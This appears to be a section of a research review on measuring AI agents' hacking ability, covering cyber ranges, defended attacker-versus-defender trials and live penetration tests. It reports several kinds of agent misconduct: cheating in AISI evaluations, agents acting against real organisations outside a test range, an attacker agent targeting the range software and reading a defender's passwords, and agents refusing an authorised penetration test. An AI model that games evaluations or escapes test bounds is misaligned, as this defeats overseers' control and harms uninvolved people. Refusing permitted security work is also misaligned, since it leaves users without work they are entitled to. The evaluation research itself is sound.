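Suppose an agent at Brackwell has 20 leads to investigate, only one of which is useful, and each takes five million tokens. If the agent picks leads at random, a limit of 25 million tokens lets it investigate five and gives it a 25% chance of finding the useful one. With 100 million tokens, it can investigate all 20 and is certain to find it, so its score is four times as high even though the agent is no more skilled.

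AISI has studied this effect twice. In early 2026, it worked with Irregular, a company that tests models on offensive security tasks, and concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. Around the middle of the year, it reported that raising the token limits changed the measured ability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. The apparent rate of improvement would change if newer models made better use of extra tokens, because a low limit would then hide more of their ability than of older models' ability.

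A higher token limit can raise scores without changing how models compare. AISI matched open models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks, allowing 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and found the same matches with 50 million tokens on its full set of 96 tasks.

Extra tokens also do little to help a model that is stuck. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI points out that one cannot tell from such a result whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan.

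### A network with no planted way in

After Mythos Preview's success in April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with SpecterOps, followed many recommended defensive practices, and had NCSC review the design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers also "threat-modelled" the network, which means they worked out how attackers might approach it and chose defences accordingly.

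In The Last Ones, the designers know all 32 steps to the objective, but in Zero Energy they planted no route, so a model has to find one they did not intend. This makes a failure hard to interpret, since the model may lack the skill or the network may have no route. The first successful run at AISI showed that a route existed. RangeFactory avoids this problem by keeping only networks that an agent has already broken into.

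AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Both figures cover model usage but not the work of building and operating the range. Time limits can matter a lot, since RangeBench's one-hour limit would have stopped all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they succeeded.

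The model might still fail sometimes after twelve successes in a row, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of such a streak. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is slightly weaker because the count excludes any unfinished runs, which might have ended in failure.

AISI says that besides reusing known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Claude Code often wrote its own scripts in the CheckMate study, where this was a weakness, but a model is more likely to need a tool that does not exist yet on a network with no planted flaw.

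Evaluators also have to check that the successes are genuine. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Safeguards off, no defender and a start inside the network

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results may greatly overstate what a member of the public could get them to do. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors high-risk users and refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

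An intruder using the public model would face all of these obstacles. How often they would stop an intrusion is unclear, because an attack involves a long series of requests and the refusal rate was measured on a set of test requests. The results apply more directly to anyone who has the model without its safeguards, such as OpenAI or a thief who copied it.

Zero Energy also had no active defender. The models had to get past its security controls, but nobody was there to investigate an alarm, lock an account or disconnect a machine. A defender would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, and almost two days to notice GPT-6 Astra's. A security team on duty day and night might well have interrupted these runs. At a company like Brackwell, where nobody may be watching at night, the fastest run could have started after closing time and finished before morning.

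A setup error in the test also gave the models a starting point inside the network, so the results do not show that either model could have reached the objective from the internet. They are more relevant to what could happen after an employee opens a malicious attachment or an attacker steals a working login. The Last Ones also starts after the first break-in.

The error complicates the claim that Zero Energy had no planted way in, because it gave the models unintended access even though AISI did not plant it. Real networks contain mistakes too, and finding them is part of a penetration tester's job. But the error weakens Zero Energy as a measure of how well a hardened design resists attack, and only runs without the error can show how much it helped the models.

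The result supports the claim that the models can reliably take over a hardened network without human help if they start inside it, have no safeguards and can work undisturbed for many hours. This is narrower than the headlines suggest, but it is still a large change since April, when the best model completed the attack on a weakly defended network with a planted route in three of ten attempts.

NCSC responded to the result on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh writes that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

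AISI expects to test frontier models from other developers next, which will show whether only OpenAI's models have this ability. Those tests will not measure how the Astra models would perform against a defender or when starting from outside the network.

### Irregular's tests on real products

In September 2026, Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on three other sets of tasks. The largest, FrontierCyber, contains 226 challenges that use current commercial and open-source products. Each challenge gives the model an objective, such as running a program on a particular system. Nobody plants a flaw in the products, so the model may have to find a zero-day, a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about.

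Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| Long attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
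| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular assigned difficulty levels by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and its predictions were poor below the Elite level. GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. GPT-6 Astra's 39% on Hard challenges is therefore weaker evidence that it can handle difficult targets than the label suggests. The overall rise from 34 to 86 is better evidence of improvement because it does not depend on the labels.

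GPT-6 Astra found a serious new flaw in a widely used open-source database that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also found a new flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the protective layer that confines web pages, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. Irregular is reporting all the new flaws to the organisations responsible.

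Irregular concludes that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's result, and a difference in models can't explain it, because GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy. More likely, the two organisations mean different things by "hardened". In a FrontierCyber challenge, a model generally has to defeat a particular product. A company network has many products, accounts and settings, and an attacker may need only one combination that the network's designers overlooked. Zero Energy's setup error may also have made it less hardened than AISI intended.

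GPT-6 Astra scored no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on evasion (avoiding detection or getting past defences), despite large gains in other skills. Zero Energy had no defender to evade, so its results could reflect those gains without testing evasion.

Irregular's tests also suggest that the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models was smaller than it looks on Zero Energy. The success rate roughly doubled on Irregular's long scenarios, but rose from 0% to 100% on Zero Energy. A range with one final objective can make a moderate gain in ability look much larger, because a model that gets stuck just before the end scores the same as one that never gets started.

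Both sets of results matter for the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Irregular's results don't establish the zero-day ability, since GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenge and beat no fully hardened target. Zero Energy is closer to a test of end-to-end attacks, and AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. The case would be stronger if the models had started outside the network and faced a defender.

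### How far behind open-weight models are

Disabled safeguards would matter less if a model of similar ability were free to download. Anyone can run an open-weight model privately and remove its safeguards, because its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

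The estimate comes from matching each open model with an older closed model that performed about as well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models even when it came out seven months earlier.

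AISI gives less weight to the comparison on ranges because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also did little to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Kimi K3, another leading open model, was not yet available to download. It did best on RangeBench, but a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart found that it still trailed the leading American closed models.

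Open models were much cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A low price makes repeated attempts affordable, which helps when success depends partly on luck but not when the model always stalls at the same step.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. With the same lag, an open model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. This is a rough projection, because the open models in AISI's comparison had matched closed models released by February 2026, before the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

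### Five months of work, solved at first use

AISI had expected Zero Energy to last as a test. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests the first time, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes AISI as caught off guard by the speed of progress. Zero Energy took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took place from 10 to 13 November.

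In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models were learning to hack faster than anyone could build tests for them. Within a few months, models had gone from completing none of their runs on The Last Ones to completing six in ten.

Success rates on Zero Energy still distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models, and may also distinguish models from other developers. They no longer distinguish the two Astra models from each other, since both succeeded every time they finished. However, GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost 61% less. Time and cost show how efficiently a model can attack this network, but not how much harder a network it could handle.

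Replacing such a range is slow because the work depends on scarce experts. SpecterOps now sells dozens of ready-made scenarios for testing AI models, and RangeFactory can build ranges automatically. But RangeFactory keeps only the ranges its own agent can complete, so they are unlikely to challenge a much stronger model for long. Without that check, a builder can make harder networks but cannot know whether one is solvable until a model solves it.

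More capable agents are also harder to contain within a range. AISI has had to strengthen the security of its test environments since the summer, when it found that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations.

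## Dynamic Cyber Ranges: attacking a network that is being defended

Zero Energy had no active defender, and almost none of the other tests described so far had one either. Researchers like to repeat an attack from an identical starting point, but a defender changes the network differently during each attack. Some researchers also leave defences out on purpose, as Choi and colleagues did with endpoint protection. Ghanem described adding defensive tools to AISI's ranges, but an alarm does not stop an attacker unless someone responds to it. In May 2026, AISI acknowledged that its evidence did not show how models would perform "against defended enterprise systems", according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

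If Brackwell's IT manager noticed the testers on the file-transfer server, she could lock the backup account, which would close their route to the accounts department. She could also disconnect the server and rebuild it, and the testers would then need another way into the network while the staff were looking for them. An agent that guesses a thousand passwords on an undefended range loses only time and tokens, but at Brackwell the guesses could alert the staff and lose the agent its foothold.

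### One agent attacks while another defends

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent against several networks, first alone and then with another agent defending the same network. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

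Two of the networks, one with six machines and one with 30, came from MHBench, a public collection. Each machine held a flag, and sessions lasted an hour. The researchers tested three arrangements: one defender on a single machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender controlling all the machines.

CYBER RANGES, a company that sells exercises to armed forces and governments, supplied two more realistic ranges. One imitates a technology company with about 20 machines. The other, a military exercise with about 15 machines, connects a healthcare provider and a government agency. On these ranges, the attacker's score is the number of machines it fully controls. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring system. It could change passwords, block traffic, stop programs, isolate machines and set up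 decoys. The attacker knew only the addresses of the outermost systems.

| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six machines, one defended | 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| Six machines, all defended | 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, one defended | 20 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| 30 machines, all defended | 20 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Technology company | 11 machines | 6 | 11 |
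| Military exercise | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

The paper reports 20 defended sessions, apparently one for each combination of network, arrangement and defending model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that defences vary from run to run and need statistical evaluation.

They also say that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% matches the result at the technology company, where the attacker took six machines instead of 11, but several of their other results fall outside the range. When alias2-mini defended that company, the attacker took as many machines as it had with no defender. Defending one machine out of 30 made almost no difference, because the attacker used identical machines nearby. The paper credits one of these defenders with 33% success, even though the attacker captured the same 20 flags as before and had never been able to reach the other ten.

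People wrote the agents' instructions, gave them access and typed "continue" when an agent paused. They also had to tighten the rules, because the attacker sometimes targeted the software that ran the range when a defender blocked its route. In one session, the attacker read the defender's instructions, which included passwords, on a computer the two agents shared, so the researchers moved the agents to separate machines.

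### What the defenders prevented

The fall from 16 machines to zero on the military range exaggerates the defender's effect because the defended attacks were much shorter. The undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take all 16 machines. The researchers stopped the two defended attacks after about seven and five hours, when the attacker was no longer making progress. In an undefended session of just over four hours, the attacker took three machines, all firewalls.

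Claude Opus 4.6 actively defended this range. It removed malware left by a simulated earlier intrusion, tightened the firewalls, detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender never detected the attack, and it put its firewall rules on its own machine, so they protected no other machine. The attacker still took over no machines. The researchers attribute this to existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which may also explain part of Opus's success.

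At the technology company, the attack took about 12 hours with Opus defending and just over four without a defender. The drop from 11 machines to six is less convincing, because the 11 comes from the better of two undefended sessions. The other also ended at six, after some workstations had crashed.

The attacker eventually took over this company's central account system despite the defender. Opus had changed the passwords there but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new passwords. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus. The early detection helped little, because alias2-mini changed no passwords and locked itself out of its own machine after four hours.

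Six of the paper's nine authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents. The other three work for CYBER RANGES. The paper declares no competing interests, although it concludes that small in-house models can be "competent defenders against frontier-class attackers". The evidence for this is weak because alias2-mini did not detect the attack on the military range, and its complete defences on the larger MHBench network worked by cutting off the servers.

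### Keeping the business running

The MHBench defenders had instructions to keep services available, but on the 30-machine network, every defence that stopped the attacker completely also made every server unreachable. A defence like that would take Brackwell's ordering website offline. The researchers did not measure how long services stayed up on any of the networks, so it is unknown how much the other successful defences disrupted them.

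An earlier study by some of the same researchers did measure it. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes between two teams of agents using Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). Each team defended one machine while attacking the other team's identical machine, and the competition platform checked whether services were working.

The defenders fixed at least one vulnerability in 25 of 46 cases (54.3%). They did so while maintaining full availability in only 11 (23.9%), and they also kept the attacker out in only seven (15.2%). Some agents broke settings unrelated to the vulnerability. Even the count of seven may overstate how well the defenders did, because it includes matches in which the attacker never found a weakness to exploit.

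A defender on a busy network also has to tell attacks from ordinary work. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) built a 37-machine network where simulated employees sent email, opened files and logged in to other machines. A defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. The defender's penalty grew with each action it took and each machine the attacker controlled.

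One automated defender followed a simple rule and reacted to every alert, while others had learned by trial and error in a simulation. None of them were language models. Five people with experience reading security logs also defended the network, three against one version of the attacker and two against the other. The table gives average costs with the simulated employees at work, so lower is better.

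| Defender | Attacker heading for the payroll machine | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Best trained program | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Doing nothing about the attacker heading for payroll led to a lower cost than using any of the automated defenders, and the human defenders at best matched it. The human defenders cut the cost by almost three quarters against the other attacker. The simulated employees made a large difference to the automated defenders. Without them, the best trained defender had fewer false alarms to react to, and its cost against the payroll attacker was only 3,214.

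These rankings depend on the penalties assigned to outages and intrusions, and a company that cared more about secrecy would rank the defenders differently. But a range with no penalty for outages will reward a defender for shutting everything down.

### Decoy credentials and automatic lockout

A less disruptive response is to cut off only the attacker, which requires identifying them. One method uses a decoy credential, a fake password or key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Anyone who tries it is probably an intruder, and software can revoke their access at once.

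*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, November 2026) tested this on a mock service that held invented records. In the undefended version, a page meant for developers leaked a real key. A small language model had 20 sessions under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Sessions in which the agent took the records | Sessions in which the agent lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 |
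| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Decoy key in place of the leaked one | 0 of 20 | 19 |

All the measured prevention came from removing the leak. The decoy identified the agent and locked it out, which could matter on a larger network where the agent might otherwise look for another weakness.

In a separate scripted test, a login to a decoy system triggered the lockout. The service refused the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login, while a legitimate user completed all 100 requests. This response was much narrower than blocking traffic to every server, but the timing comes from a single run.

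The study used one synthetic target and two small models, with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about frontier models on real networks. The agents in the main experiment were told where to look. Each condition had only 20 sessions, so zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. In an exploratory run, the larger model found the real key and never touched decoys placed elsewhere.

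A company's own agents can also set off decoy alarms. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an authorised agent that already had a valid key picked up the decoy key, used it and lost its access. A decoy alarm is therefore weaker evidence of an intruder when legitimate agents are on the network, and Ghifiardi recommends limited, reversible responses such as the study's 15-minute lockout.

### Why one defended result does not predict another

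The two CYBER RANGES networks appeared again in *Synthetic APTs*, where agents imitated five government-linked groups. Balassone and colleagues ran 20 attacks against the same two defending models. They classed all ten attacks on the technology company as compromises and all ten on the military range as defended or stalemates, whichever model was defending. They attribute the difference to network layout, since the military range separates its parts much more strictly. A defender would therefore have looked far better if tested only on the military range than if tested only at the technology company.

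The defender still affected how far the attacks spread. At the technology company, the attacker took an average of 4.6 machines against Opus and 9.8 against alias2-mini. Results also varied widely with the same defender. Opus lost between two and eight machines, and in the worst case it never noticed the attacker. The classification doesn't fully reflect how far an attack spread. In one session on each range, the attacker took two machines, which counted as a compromise at the technology company but as a defence on the military range, where the defender's session had already ended.

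A defender may also fail on a new network because the evidence looks different. ARENA, the system Barbieri and colleagues used to compare log formats, also sorts a defender's failures by cause. These causes include blaming the wrong machine, reading more records than allowed, and isolating an important machine before collecting evidence from it.

Besides the two simple programs, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same ransomware attack. It detected all five malicious steps in two log formats but only one in the third, although all three formats contained the necessary evidence. They ran this test only once, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. The researchers also designed a test for mobile phone networks but did not run it.

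The amount of harmless activity also affects how accurate the alarms are. The logs included three harmless events that resembled attack steps. All of the simple programs' alarms were correct when these events were removed, but only 29% were correct when each event was repeated four times. A defender tuned on a range with little harmless activity could therefore overwhelm the staff of a busy company with false alarms.

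None of these studies meets all the conditions for a realistic test of a defender. Such a test would have the defender protect a network that people are using and would deduct points for interrupting them. The defender would not know when an attack was coming, whereas the MHBench defenders had been told that one was imminent. It would have only the authority of an ordinary security team, which at Brackwell could not change every password on a weekday morning without asking first. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with different attackers, since Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say theirs was noisy and probably made detection look easier than it would be in practice.

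Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will remain useful as models improve, because the defenders will improve too. But if both sides change, a score does not show which one got better, and two attackers that always score zero cannot be ranked. Comparing attackers over time requires a fixed defender, which may become too easy for newer models, as The Last Ones did. The attacking models in these studies were also weaker than the Astra models, so the results do not show whether a defender would have stopped the attacks on Zero Energy.

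## ARTEMIS and other trials on working networks

Nobody loses work when an attack on a cyber range goes wrong, even if the range includes simulated employees. On a working network, a heavy scan can slow a service people depend on, and the owner has to decide what to do about each weakness the testers report.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several agents test the same working network at a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets, seven open to the internet and five reachable only through the university's private connection. The professionals and agents all started with accounts that had a student's rights. The professionals received $2,000 each for about ten hours' work within four days.

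### How ARTEMIS ranked

ARTEMIS is a harness the researchers built for long tests. A supervising model keeps a task list and gives jobs to other agents, each with instructions written for that job. Another component tries to reproduce every finding before submitting it, and rejects duplicates and anything out of scope. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the harness summarises the work and starts a new session. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours this way, although the researchers scored only the first ten, while OpenAI's Codex stopped in under 20 minutes.

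The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS. One used GPT-5 (August 2025) throughout. The other switched between five supervising models, including Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), and used Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) for the other agents. All of these are more than a year older than the Astra models.

Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, plus up to ten points for how hard it was to detect and up to ten for how hard it was to exploit. If a tester confirmed a weakness without exploiting it, the tester earned no exploitation points and lost a fifth of their value from the total. A critical flaw rated 3 for both kinds of difficulty was therefore worth 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 points if exploited, and 8 + 3 − 0.6 = 10.4 if only confirmed.

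| Place | Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 5–6 | Two professionals | 7 each | 100% | 68.4 and 65.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 4 to 6 | 83% to 100% | 39.0 to 53.0 |
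| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 3 and 4 | 75% and 100% | 25.4 and 26.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Three other systems found nothing. Claude Code, which did well in the CheckMate study, refused the task, as did a system called MAPTA. Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance.

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, and would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, so its high place does not depend much on how the researchers combined the two. Their decision not to penalise invalid findings did help it. ARTEMIS submitted two invalid findings and finished 5.2 points ahead of the next professional, so a penalty of three points for each would have put it third. The winning professional also had an advantage, having studied the university's public systems extensively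 before the test.

Each agent had one scored run, and the researchers acknowledge that the samples were too small for statistical tests. The ranking shows that an agent from 2025 could compete with professionals on this network, but not how often it would.

The harness seems to have mattered more here than on short tasks. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Cybench tasks involve only one machine, so keeping track of the test matters less.

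### What ARTEMIS cost

The GPT-5 version, which came seventh, cost $18.21 an hour in model fees. The paper's abstract compares this with $60 an hour for a professional. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

The $60 hourly rate is an average American tester's salary divided by working hours. It excludes an employer's other costs, and participants in the study earned about $200 an hour. The agents' figures exclude the cost of the people who supervised them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agents can be cheap to run than that using them would cut the cost of a whole test to a third.

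### Missed weaknesses and false alarms

Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that gave anyone control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS could not operate the page's graphical controls. It searched for published flaws in the product, reported some minor configuration faults and moved on.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, with up to two hours for each level of hint. It found each one at least once. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS had trouble recognising weaknesses, not exploiting them. This is plausible, but even the vaguest hint named the machine, so the agent also had much less of the network to search.

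In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a factory password because the server returned a normal response. The response had sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have seen at once. Across the two versions of ARTEMIS, 15 of 22 findings were valid (68%), compared with 69 of the professionals' 71 (97%).

Working without a browser also helped ARTEMIS once. An old server had a management page with encryption so outdated that modern browsers wouldn't open it. The professionals gave up, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. ARTEMIS could also investigate up to eight leads at once, whereas one professional noted a promising server and never returned to it. But the best professionals tended to use a weakness to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported it straight away and looked for another. That approach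 is better suited to a test that rewards separate findings than to one with a single final objective.

### How people supervised the agents

A member of the research team watched each agent at all times and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. These observers were computer science students with security experience, and the university's IT department had trained them for the study. Someone from that department also monitored the network for problems.

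No agent left the agreed scope or did anything the researchers considered unsafe. But someone was watching every agent, so the study can't show what would have happened without monitoring.

The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. As on Zero Energy, the results are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could avoid detection. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, as most take one to two weeks.

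### The UK government's search of its own code

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a trial run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between NCSC and the UK's science and technology department. In weekly sessions over a month, teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search the government's public source code for weaknesses, which could affect services in use. This was not a penetration test, because the teams read code rather than attacking running systems.

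The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Each team designed its own method. One sent code through six agents, each of which challenged the previous one's conclusions, and then a person checked every line of the results and removed false alarms. Another ran conventional scanners first and had models investigate what the scanners reported.

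Some of the 407 weaknesses were already known and covered by other protections. Others were new and serious, including one that would have let an outsider run programs on a machine that handled automated work for an important digital service. The centre does not say how many weaknesses were critical, but it says that departments fixed all of the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

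The trial has since grown. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that two pilots produced 1,352 findings from 548 code repositories across 18 departments, and that the government has allotted £24 million to expand the work. The government has still not published a breakdown of the findings by severity.

A count of findings also does not show how many weaknesses remain. In November, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported that an outside researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws in government code.

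The centre concluded that the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model, and that models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. The trial did not compare designs or models under controlled conditions, so these conclusions are the organisers' impressions.

### AISI attacks a copy of its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from July 2026, gives more detail about the checking. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for faulty settings in the cloud platform where its researchers work. They used a staging copy, a separate installation for trying out changes. It held no real data but had the same settings and defences as the working platform, so the findings applied to both. The simulated attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access.

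The staff tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent read the platform's source code. In the second, an agent attacked the staging copy by itself. In the third, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

Having the model read the code took the least work to set up and produced the most reports labelled high or critical. An experienced engineer who knew the platform then found that many of these problems were less serious than the model had rated them or could not be exploited. Some were trade-offs that AISI had made on purpose, and others were already prevented by another part of the platform. Because of this review, the method took the most human time overall, and it needed the most experienced engineers.

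The other two methods, an unsupervised agent and a researcher working with a model, both found the same serious fault, which AISI had not known about. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other researchers' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time. Human direction was not essential for this discovery, since the unsupervised agent also made it, but people were still needed to judge it.

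AISI says it fixed "several real issues" but does not give the number of reports or real faults, so readers cannot calculate the exercise's false alarm rate.

The exercise also tested detection. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the unsupervised agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials. These results are useful evidence about defended systems, although nobody was trying to stop the agent.

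### XBOW's record on HackerOne

HackerOne is a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems, often for a reward called a bug bounty. In 2025, an automated tester from the company XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's American ranking. According to the company's own account, *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports.

| What the organisation decided | Reports |
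|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw | 130 |
| Accepted the report but had not fixed the flaw | 303 |
| Had not decided yet | 158 |
| Someone had already reported it | 208 |
| "Informative" | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Organisations had reached a decision on 886 of XBOW's reports and accepted 433 of them (49%), which contradicts XBOW's statement that they confirmed every submission as a real security issue. About half of the decided reports therefore gave the organisation nothing new that it wanted to act on. Not all of these were errors, since a duplicate describes a real flaw, and some "informative" reports were about kinds of flaw that the organisation's rules excluded.

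XBOW describes the discoveries as fully automated. Programs called validators checked each one, for instance by opening a web page to see whether the attack ran. XBOW's security staff then reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The company doesn't say how many reports its staff rejected, so the 49% applies to the tool and its reviewers together, and the tool alone may have done worse.

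The most independent evidence comes from HackerOne, whose co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop (*Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*) that XBOW's average impact score was about 17 on a scale of 1 to 50, which reflects mostly low- and medium-severity flaws. XBOW's figures for a 90-day period are roughly consistent with this, as organisations rated two thirds of the flaws medium or low. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, disputed that the tool found only simple flaws, and also said that it earned less in rewards than it cost to run.

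*XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that the tool had reached first place worldwide by August 2025, and that the company was turning to customers' systems before they go into use. A ranking based on reports cannot show what a tester missed, because nobody has a full list of the flaws in the organisations' systems. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for another security company, Ethiack, argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* that existing benchmarks still give limited guidance on which agents will do best against real targets. They propose running each agent repeatedly and comparing its findings with a list of known flaws that people keep up to date.

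### What people add on a working system

People set the limits in all of these trials. XBOW used language models to read organisations' rules about what outsiders may test, and people made some corrections. One organisation still removed XBOW for breaking a ban on automatic scanners. Someone has to think of a limit, such as Brackwell's ban on touching the warehouse controls, and write it down before an agent can follow it.

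To protect fragile services, Lin and colleagues watched the agents on a live network, whereas AISI ran its test on a copy of a network. A copy is safer, but many organisations don't have one that matches the original. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports a concern that many AI tools scan by brute force where a human tester would probe more discreetly. None of these trials measured how much disruption agents caused compared with people.

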